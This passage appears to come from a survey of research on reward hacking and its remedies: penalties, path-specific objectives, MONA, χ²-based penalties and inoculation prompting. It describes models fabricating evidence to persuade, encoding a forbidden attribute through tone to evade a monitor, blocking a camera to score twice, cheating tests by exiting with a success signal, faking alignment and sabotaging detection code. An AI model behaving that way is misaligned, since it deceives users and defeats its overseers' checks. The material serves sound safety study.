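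They analysed 8,800 games from the two models. Some prosecutors had ordinary instructions, some had to use a single named strategy, and some had the full list of permitted and forbidden ones. The analysis went as follows:

1. A judging model recorded whether each strategy appeared in the game (1 or 0).
2. From this record and from the juror's final belief, Wei and colleagues subtracted the average effects of the trial and of the combination of model and instructions.
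3. They correlated what was left of the two.

The subtraction keeps a strategy from looking effective merely because models used it more in trials with strong evidence.

Misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe had some of the largest positive correlations with belief, and training had amplified these three strategies most. Logical argument and anchoring (giving the juror an early reference point) also correlated positively with belief. Sound and dishonest strategies both earned reward, so training could favour whichever were easiest for the policy to discover and use. A prosecutor can invent an exhibit in any trial, but a good logical argument needs evidence to build on. Part of the correlation for logic may come from invented evidence that prosecutors presented in a logical order.

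### What made the prosecutor more honest

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies with the stubborn juror. *Guidance* put definitions of all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbade the misaligned ones. *Clean demonstrations* were 614 games in which the judge had found no misaligned strategy. Before reinforcement learning began, the model learned to imitate these games, which came from either the model itself or GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. The *penalty* lowered a game's reward by 0.3 for each misaligned strategy the judge found in it.

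| Remedy | When measured | Change in misaligned strategies per game, Qwen3-4B | Change, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Guidance and penalty | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
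| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and penalty | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

The effects of guidance and demonstrations did not last when the models were rewarded only for belief shift. The models quickly returned to misaligned strategies, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest than the others. In some games, the model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and then used them in its argument.

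The penalty produced a lasting improvement but made the prosecutors less persuasive. With guidance and the penalty, belief shift rose by 27.3% for the smaller model and 26.0% for the larger one. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations raised these gains to 31.0% and 48.5%, making this combination better on both measures. Training on belief shift alone, without guidance, had raised it by about 76% and 132%. The difference overstates how much useful persuasion was lost by making the prosecutors more honest, because some of the extra persuasion came from invented evidence, which doesn't help anyone who wants a correct verdict.

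Coercion declined more than distortion, possibly in part because of how the penalty is applied. The judge gives one verdict on each strategy for the whole game, so a prosecutor that invents six exhibits receives the same 0.3 penalty as one that invents a single exhibit. The judge also lists each fabricated claim, so a developer could penalise them individually.

Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes. Wei and colleagues showed models their own false claims and asked whether each was true. Models from later in training accepted more of these claims as true than earlier ones, and all models accepted more when they had to answer as a prosecutor. This suggested another remedy: training the models to recognise fabrications. The training examples were invented claims, real evidence, real evidence with one detail altered, and paraphrases of real evidence. The altered and paraphrased examples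 made it harder for models to pass by judging style or length.

The models learned to identify fabrications almost perfectly, yet they used about as many misaligned strategies as models trained on belief shift alone. Fabrication still raised their reward, so a model that could recognise an invented exhibit had no incentive to leave it out. The penalty reduced misaligned strategies but did not make the models much better at recognising fabrications.

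All these figures depend on the judge, which was the same model that played the juror and supplied the penalty. A policy could therefore have learned to avoid detection instead of becoming honest. People reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 games, played either before any training or half-way through penalty training, and agreed with 95% of them. But they saw the verdicts first, which may have influenced them. The judge also counts only invented specifics as false information, such as a named witness, a document or a date, so a policy can still mislead the juror with vaguer suggestions without being penalised.

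### Sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for the same effect in three competitive markets. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini, each with a different biography, commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the message the majority chose and, in the runs shown below, to predict the comments as well.

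GPT-4o compared the messages with the original product description, biography or article. The table's win rate is the share of contests the trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% means no gain. The last two columns show the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o detected the harm.

| Task and model | Win rate | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
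| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts also increased for both models.

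The paper's abstract makes this trade-off look more consistent than it is. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. On social media, the run with the largest gain in engagement did produce the reported 188.6% increase in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

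Deception and success did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate while hardly selling better, and Llama's posts became more engaging while containing less disinformation. The covariance formula allows for both results, because the direction of the drift depends on which of a model's messages the audience prefers. The changes were also much smaller than in the Old Bailey games. Training a model to imitate the better of two drafts is mild optimisation, so El and Zou's results may understate what a longer run of reinforcement learning would do.

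Simulated customers may not behave like real ones. In the one comparison with people, participants were asked which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same as its win rate with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the simulation matches real customers' responses to sales pitches, but El and Zou did not repeat the comparison for votes or engagement. They also acknowledge research showing that simulated people can misrepresent real behaviour and amplify the underlying model's biases.

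The simulated audience chose between messages without seeing the product description or the article, so the seller lost nothing by making a false claim. A real customer may return a disappointing product or stop trusting the shop. A reward based on later returns and complaints would penalise some of the deception, but not the deception that customers never discovered.

### Counting one path and blocking another

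A judge can compare a sales pitch with a product description. Engagement is harder to police because a recommender system can increase clicks without stating anything false, by changing what its users like. The causal graph has three paths from a recommendation to the reward:

recommendation → clicks now → reward

recommendation → user's loyalty → later clicks → reward

recommendation → user's tastes → later clicks → reward

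The designers want to earn people's loyalty by offering them what they already like, not by gradually making their tastes more predictable. Penalising bad tastes would require someone to decide which tastes people ought to have.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose leaving that question open and removing any incentive to influence tastes. They call a variable *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if controlling it could change the agent's reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) frames this as whether it would matter if the agent could choose its influence on that variable separately from its other effects. In a causal graph, this incentive can exist only if a path runs from the agent's action through the variable to the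 reward.

Let U(a, Z) be the total reward after recommendation a when the user's tastes develop as Z. Ordinary training maximises

E[U(a, Z_a)],

where Z_a is how tastes develop after a. A path-specific objective replaces these tastes with the ones that would have followed a default recommendation ā:

E[U(a, Z_ā)].

Clicks and loyalty still respond to a, but the calculation treats tastes as if the recommender had done something else.

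Suppose a recommender shows a user one article a day for two days. The user clicks on gardening articles with probability 0.6 and on celebrity gossip with probability 0.5. Seeing gossip on the first day raises the probability for gossip to 0.9 on the second, while seeing gardening changes nothing. Ordinary training favours starting with gossip, which gets an average of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 clicks, against 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for gardening. If the user's tastes are instead held at their original values, gardening is the best choice on the second day, so starting with gossip averages 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 clicks. Starting with gardening still averages 1.2 and is now the better choice.

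The developer can set the baseline for tastes in three ways. The most principled is to simulate how tastes would develop under a trusted default policy. A simpler option is to use a rule for how tastes usually change on their own, and the simplest is to hold them at their current values.

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more loyal when they clicked and more interested in whatever they saw. At regular intervals, the training procedure replaced the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful ones, and the path-specific versions measured success using baseline tastes. All three slowed the drift in tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy or appreciably affecting loyalty, and they added less than 15% to the training time.

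Tastes still drifted even with random recommendations. In the invented example, if the user had begun with a slight preference for gossip, the path-specific objective would also have recommended gossip, and the user's taste for it would have grown. The method removes the incentive to change people, but does not make the policy avoid changing them. It therefore protects users only if their tastes are *stable*, meaning that influence without an incentive is unlikely to harm them. If the content that most interests a user also radicalises them, an accurate recommender will do harm even with no incentive to change their views.

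To compute a path-specific objective, the developer needs to know:

- which variables are delicate, which is partly a moral judgement;
- how recommendations, tastes, loyalty and clicks affect one another;
- what users' tastes are now, at least approximately;
- how those tastes would have developed under the default.

The last is the hardest because nobody can observe a user who clicks in response to one series of recommendations while their tastes develop in response to another. Experiments alone cannot identify the effect beyond a single time step, so the developer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

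In the persuasion game, the reward is the change in the juror's beliefs, so blocking every path through those beliefs would leave nothing to reward. But a developer could block only the path through invented claims, by deleting them before the juror reads the argument and rewarding the change in belief that the remaining text produces. Fabrication would then bring no reward, and the developer would not have to choose the size of a penalty. The method would still depend on a detector to find the invented claims, and it would delete any true claims that the detector flagged by mistake.

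### Rewarding one step at a time

A method called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, blocks every path that runs through later steps, so the developer does not have to list the delicate variables. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it for *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a policy gets a high reward through several steps that would not have earned it separately. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a that maximises

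r(s_i, a) + expected future rewards,

where s_i is the current situation. MONA instead maximises

r(s_i, a) + A(s_i, a),

where A is an overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The policy can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer recognises each step as worthwhile.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. Suppose trivial and thorough tests both get a reward of 0.9, but the code scores 1.0 on the trivial tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours trivial tests, with a total of 1.9 against 1.5. MONA counts only the 0.9 when it trains the test-writing step,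 so it favours neither kind. In the experiment, ordinary training did produce simple tests and high scores, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured scores were lower but the code was better.

In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It almost never triggered the monitor, and it scored higher than was possible without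 using nationality. The model trained with MONA came close to the highest score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

In the remaining experiment, an agent on a small grid was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data in the original release. After ordinary training, a neural-network agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes. After MONA, it never did so, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

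The approval in that experiment came from a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced it with classifiers trained to recognise intended and hacking behaviour, the best run still had no hacking but achieved the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of episodes. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that seldom completes the task has few chances to hack. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Longer training could improve the agent or bring back the hacking.

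Approval also has to be independent of results, because an overseer who sees what succeeded and then approves it gives the same reward as ordinary training. In a variation of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten text. The policy soon learned to influence that copy through tone, and the hacking returned.

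MONA's main drawback is that it cannot reward a good plan if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Letting the agent optimise a few steps further ahead partly fixes this, but in the grid experiment a longer horizon also made hacking more likely. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended better monitoring first. They saw a stronger case for it where developers cannot accept even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitors to catch them.

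Rewarding a recommender only for immediate clicks would remove its incentive to change people's tastes, but also its incentive to earn their loyalty. A path-specific objective still rewards loyalty, whereas MONA would need an overseer, perhaps an experienced editor, to approve recommendations likely to build loyalty.

MONA does not help when a model can cheat in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, because one flattering answer can earn approval immediately. In their programming task, the model could also have written code that simply returned the expected test results. An invented exhibit in the Old Bailey game is similar. Having an overseer judge each argument before it reached the juror would remove the direct reward for changing the juror's mind, but an invented exhibit would still be rewarded whenever the overseer believed it.

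## What to do when the reward itself cannot be repaired

Sometimes a developer can't find a second measure to correct the reward, a detector that catches the harm, or an overseer who would recognise it. If they still want to use the reward, they can optimise it weakly, so that the policy learns little of either the harmful or the good behaviour. Or they can train on it fully but change the prompts, so that the model learns to misbehave only when told to.

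### Weaker incentives when part of the job is unmeasured

Economists arrived at the idea of weak incentives while thinking about jobs such as teaching. Some school reformers wanted to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, and opponents replied that teachers would then neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model in which the opponents can be right. An employee divides their attention between tasks, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total attention they give. The employer may then do best to pay a fixed wage, even if some of the work can be measured well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for every task that competes with it for attention.

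Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly works 40 hours a week and spends half of them on tested skills and half on everything else, as the school asks. The school then adds a small bonus for test scores. Teaching tested skills is no more tiring and now earns slightly more, so the teacher spends all 40 hours on them. A larger bonus would persuade the teacher to work more hours, but those would all go to tested skills too.

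Under a KL penalty, a policy's behaviour shifts gradually instead of switching suddenly like this, because each further step from the reference policy adds a larger penalty than the last. Lowering β has the same effect as raising the bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with weak ones. A developer can do something similar by setting β according to the type of prompt, with a small β for mathematics problems that have a reliable checker and a large one for advice about personal conflicts, where approval is the only signal. The separation is incomplete because the same network answers both kinds of prompt, and what it learns from one can affect how it answers the other.

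### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that optimises an incomplete proxy without any limit. In the model, people value several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but the proxy counts only some of these attributes. If optimisation converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, because any resources left there could have raised the proxy instead.

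That need not be a disaster, since the omitted attributes may matter little, but the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Suppose that, for any chosen level, total value can stay above it only if every attribute stays within a limited range, so that no gain in one attribute can make up for unlimited losses in another. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes total value below any chosen level, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough. If the limited-range condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy for which this collapse is not inevitable.

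Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path, with starting values chosen for illustration and no attribute allowed below zero.

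| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early optimisation against the proxy is useful, but the proxy score can't be used to decide when to stop, because it rises just as steadily after the best stopping point as before it.

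Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if the reward refers to every attribute, for example by penalising changes to attributes it does not otherwise include, or if they replace the proxy periodically. The content designers could switch to rewarding diversity and well-being once those had fallen too low. Somebody would still have to check both now and then, but much less often than training would require.

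The theorem shows the danger of optimising to the limit, but it has little bearing on a typical training run, where a KL penalty stops the optimisation well before that point. The things people want from a chatbot also probably don't all compete for the same resources, since an answer can become both kinder and more accurate.

### A penalty that depends on the quality of the proxy

A proxy can stop being useful when a policy moves too far from the behaviour its designers had in mind. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that designers choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour and picking a score that tracks their goal there. In a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers, a high average speed goes with short journeys as long as all the cars drive roughly as people do. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the self-driving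 cars on average speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely, while the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely.

A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is narrower than everyday use of the term, because a policy whose true reward has peaked and begun to fall is not yet hacking if it still earns more true reward than the base policy.

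Let p be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy, and let q be its gain in true reward, measured the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

q ≥ (1/r) · [p − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how different the two policies' behaviour is:

χ² = E_π[μ_π / μ_base] − 1,

where μ is how often a policy visits a situation and takes a given action there, with later steps counting for less. For a chatbot that writes single replies, μ is simply the probability of the reply.

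This holds because the proxy can be split into a part that follows the true reward and an error that is uncorrelated with it under the base policy. The error makes up 1 − r² of the proxy's variance. In the worst case, the policy moves straight towards outputs with large errors, but χ² limits how much proxy reward it can gain that way. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

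The guarantee is positive when p² exceeds (1 − r²) · χ². Since p² can never be larger than χ², the ratio p²/χ² measures the share of the policy's movement that went into raising the proxy. That share only has to exceed 19% when r = 0.9, but it has to exceed 84% when r = 0.4.

The formula is cautious. In the example of informativeness and unwarranted confidence, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is only 0.21. Training at β = 1 raised the true reward by 0.3, but the formula does not guarantee an improvement there, because p² is 1.65 and would have to exceed 4.0. The guarantee holds only when β is above about 4.2, and at that point the true reward rises by just 0.07.

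In training, the policy maximises the proxy reward minus λ · √χ², where λ = σ · √(1 − r²) and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. If the proxy is perfect, r = 1 and the penalty is zero. This penalty uses √χ² where the usual one uses KL divergence.

A χ² penalty punishes unfamiliar outputs much more severely than a KL penalty. A reply that the trained policy produces a thousand times more often than the base policy adds about 7 to the average that defines the KL divergence, but 999 to the one that defines χ². Under a KL penalty, the reward for high-scoring nonsense that the base policy would almost never produce may therefore still outweigh the penalty.

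It also covers where the policy ends up, not just what it does at each step. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looked almost the same action by action, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. The distinction disappears for single replies, but it would matter for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. There is no direct way to calculate χ² over visits, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two policies' visits apart and estimate the ratio from its output.

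The experiments covered five settings, two of which were traffic and insulin. In the third, a policy set lockdown levels in a simulated pandemic, with a proxy that left out political costs. In the fourth, a robot on a small grid watered tomatoes but also earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looked watered. The fifth was a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

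| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
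| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the disasters in the "no penalty" column. The χ² penalty also achieved about 85% of the available improvement in traffic and insulin, but only 11% in the pandemic, probably because a proxy that ignores political costs contains little information about how to reduce them. For chatbots, its advantage over the ordinary KL penalty was small. These results are a best case, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strengths using the true reward, which a developer in this position cannot do.

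### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that would have correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They solve for the worst case exactly, which leaves the policy to maximise

r · p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²).

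Here the true reward is r times the proxy plus a remainder that the proxy does not capture. In the worst case, the remainder penalises exactly what the policy has started to do more often. The formula subtracts p² from χ² because p², the part of the policy's change that raised the proxy, cannot count against the policy a second time.

With r = 0.8, p = 0.5 and χ² = 0.36, the robust version guarantees a gain of 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.175 from the earlier formula. Both guarantees turn positive once p² exceeds (1 − r²) · χ², so the same policies count as safe under both. The robust version ranks those policies more accurately by their worst case.

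If the policy does something the base policy never does, the true reward could be arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original method still sometimes did such things, because the classifier had too little training to detect them. Training the classifier more thoroughly improved the original method too.

Such a broad set of true rewards includes some absurd ones, and preparing for them can make the policy overcautious. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the developer can list, with unknown, non-negative weights. The worst-case weights show which features the policy is most likely to sacrifice. When the true reward depended on features missing from the list, this version lost some of its advantage, while the general version was hardly affected.

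Both versions had better worst-case rewards than the original method, which is only moderately impressive because they optimise the worst case. They also remained competitive on the actual true reward. A fairer test used 1,000 randomly drawn true rewards for each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic settings. The general version had the highest average and the least variation over a wide range of correlations.

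All of this requires a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose. A developer with access to experts can estimate r more directly, because r concerns only the base policy's outputs. If experts score 300 of those outputs and their scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the proxy, the true correlation probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so it would be prudent to plan for 0.3.

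Weak optimisation reduces the good effects along with the harmful ones. In the two-feature example, raising β from 1 to 4 cuts the increases in both informativeness and unwarranted confidence to a quarter. Weak optimisation is more attractive when the proxy is reliable near the base policy and misleading further away, as average speed is. If the proxy is harmful from the start, every value of β makes the answers worse, and the developer should leave the signal out.

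### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The other fallback leaves both the reward and the data as they are. Two groups published it in October 2025 under the name *inoculation prompting*. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), one training example asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number and includes a single test, that the answer for 10 should be 2. The recorded response is a function that cheats by returning 2 for every input. Training on many such examples teaches a model to cheat.

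To inoculate the model, the developer adds a sentence to the prompt saying that the code should pass the given test and fail on everything else. The cheating response stays the same, but it now correctly answers the prompt. The developer trains the model on the modified examples, then uses it without the added sentence.

Both groups favour the explanation that the model has less to learn. For example, a model might write the cheat 1% of the time from the original prompt and 90% of the time with the added sentence. If it can only cheat or not cheat, each example pushes it towards cheating in proportion to one minus that probability, which falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The training data are then evidence that the model should do what the prompt says, rather than cheat in general.

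Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four settings where the data taught a skill and a fault together:

- In programming, where every training example was a cheat, all four inoculation prompts led to more correct solutions and less cheating than ordinary training. With two of them, the model solved more problems than before training.
- In rating restaurant reviews, where a mention of ambiance always went with a high rating, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the false pattern had cost.
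- In mathematics, where the user's suggested answer was always right, most prompts asserting that the user was right made the model less likely to confirm wrong answers later.
- In replies to Reddit posts, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic, four of five prompts reduced toxicity without reducing persuasiveness.

Adding a safety instruction only when the model was in use worked less well in all four. The prompts that most strongly produced the fault in the untrained model also tended to inoculate best (correlations between 0.57 and 0.90), so a developer can screen candidate prompts without training on each one.

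The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. In the mathematics setting, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well. Asking for praise made the model praise users less afterwards, but did not stop it from confirming their mistakes.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated selectivity most clearly in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When training included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

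They also applied the method to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated ways, such as expressing hostility to humanity. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour in three different datasets. A control prompt that closely resembled a successful one but did not mention the fault did not reduce it. The models still wrote insecure code, even without the added prompt.

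### When cheating on tests spreads to other behaviour

These experiments trained models to imitate recorded responses. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reports what happens under reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in environments from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheats. One cheat was to make the program exit with a signal that the test software treats as success.

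The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also became worse on evaluations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Standard safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

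The harmful part of a mixed reward can lead to much worse behaviour than it directly rewards. For example, a developer who tolerates some cheating on tests may get sabotage as well.

Adding a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of training episodes. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a model that cheats when cheating is forbidden learns that it is a rule-breaker, which generalises to other bad behaviour, and that it does not learn this when cheating is allowed. Anthropic has since begun to use such inoculation prompts in training Claude.

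### Generating without the instruction

Under reinforcement learning, inoculation has a side effect that it lacks with recorded responses. The model now writes its own answers, and an instruction to cheat makes it cheat more and discover cheats sooner. *Recontextualisation*, which Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues described in October 2025, avoids this by using different prompts for the two halves of each training step:

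1. The model answers the ordinary prompt x, or a version that discourages cheating.
2. The reward scores the answer as usual.
3. The developer replaces x with x′, which allows or requests cheating.
4. The update changes the probability of the answer given x′, not given x.

| Method | Prompt for writing the answer | Prompt for the training update | Prompt in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | x | x | x |
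| Inoculation prompting | x′ | x′ | x |
| Recontextualisation | x | x′ | x |

Suppose one in twenty answers to the ordinary prompt is a cheat. The cheat earns a higher reward, but the model learns from it only what to do when cheating is allowed. The other nineteen answers are honest attempts, so the model also practises the task. With inoculation, most of the twenty might have been cheats.

The practice has two drawbacks. The honest answers are also paired with x′, so the model learns to solve problems properly under a prompt that allows it not to, and this improvement has to carry over to x. The update is also less accurate because it adjusts probabilities under a prompt that did not produce the answers.

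*Countdown-Code* shows why practice on the real task matters. Two Qwen models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated almost 100% of the time during training and hardly ever once the prompt was removed. But their performance on the real task did not keep improving as it did with penalties. A model that cheats in nearly every episode gets its reward without solving the problem, so there is little good behaviour for the reward to reinforce.

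### Does the model learn less harm, or less of everything?

The *conditionalisation* critique is that part of inoculation's apparent benefit comes from changing the prompt at all. A model trained with one fixed sentence in every prompt may tie everything it learns to that sentence, and then show less of both the good and the bad behaviour when the sentence is removed. Critics who repeated several of the original experiments found that irrelevant sentences sometimes suppressed behaviour too. Rewording the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways usually restored the wanted behaviour, but often brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. They still thought that inoculation had an effect of its own where it worked well.

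Figures in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting (2026)* support the critique. The table shows results for one task on two models. Leakage, scored from 0 to 1, is how much of the unwanted behaviour appears without the inoculation prompt. Retention is the share of the wanted behaviour that survives.

| Training | Qwen: leakage | Qwen: retention | Gemma: leakage | Gemma: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
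| No inoculation | 0.89 | 89.7% | 0.77 | 94.5% |
| One inoculation prompt | 0.29 | 19.3% | 0.19 | 14.3% |
| Reworded inoculation prompts | 0.65 | 71.7% | 0.22 | 23.2% |
| Stratified inoculation | 0.14 | 96.2% | 0.12 | 77.0% |
| Invented word as the prompt | 0.12 | 98.5% | 0.12 | 89.2% |

In both models, a single prompt removed most of the unwanted behaviour but also about four-fifths of the wanted behaviour. In a third model, OLMo, it halved the wanted behaviour and did not reduce leakage.

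Proponents can point to controls in the experiments by Wichers and colleagues, where irrelevant instructions, such as not using the language C#, did much worse than instructions to cheat. In the programming experiment, the model also solved more problems after training than before, so training did change it. A related suspicion, that a prompt describing exactly what the data show leaves the model nothing to learn, therefore cannot be the full explanation there. But the same experiment casts doubt on the proponents' own explanation. The model had no previous training in following instructions, and the inoculation prompts did not make it cheat before training, so they could not have made the cheats less surprising at the start.

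*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a more constructive reply, stratified inoculation. The developer picks out a small set of examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one, repeats them often, and pairs them with varied ordinary prompts. Only the remaining examples get the inoculation prompt. The clean examples show the model what to do when nobody asks for bad behaviour. In the table, this nearly removes the trade-off for Qwen and greatly reduces it for Gemma. The method requires clean examples, which are easy to find when the unwanted behaviour is cheating on tests but much harder to find when it is subtle flattery. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a small add-on to the model's weights that produces the unwanted behaviour during training. The basic version suppressed that behaviour strongly but kept less of the wanted behaviour than prompting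 did.

After inoculation, the model can also still produce the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained a model to associate misbehaviour with a special token and found that every related cue it tested raised misalignment. Prompts that negated the inoculation instruction often did so too. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the behaviour returns most strongly under prompts that put the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training, and similar wording predicts its return less well. A developer therefore cannot find the dangerous prompts just by searching for phrases like the one used in training. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave on request. They suggest adding examples in which the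 model refuses harmful requests.

### Sycophancy without correction

To correct sycophancy, training should get a model to stop endorsing false claims and also to say what is true. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tested this with problems about greatest common divisors, as Wichers and colleagues had done, but rebuilt the test so that models could not pass it by a shortcut. It covered 16 inoculation prompts, placed either before or after the user's message, with four training runs each.

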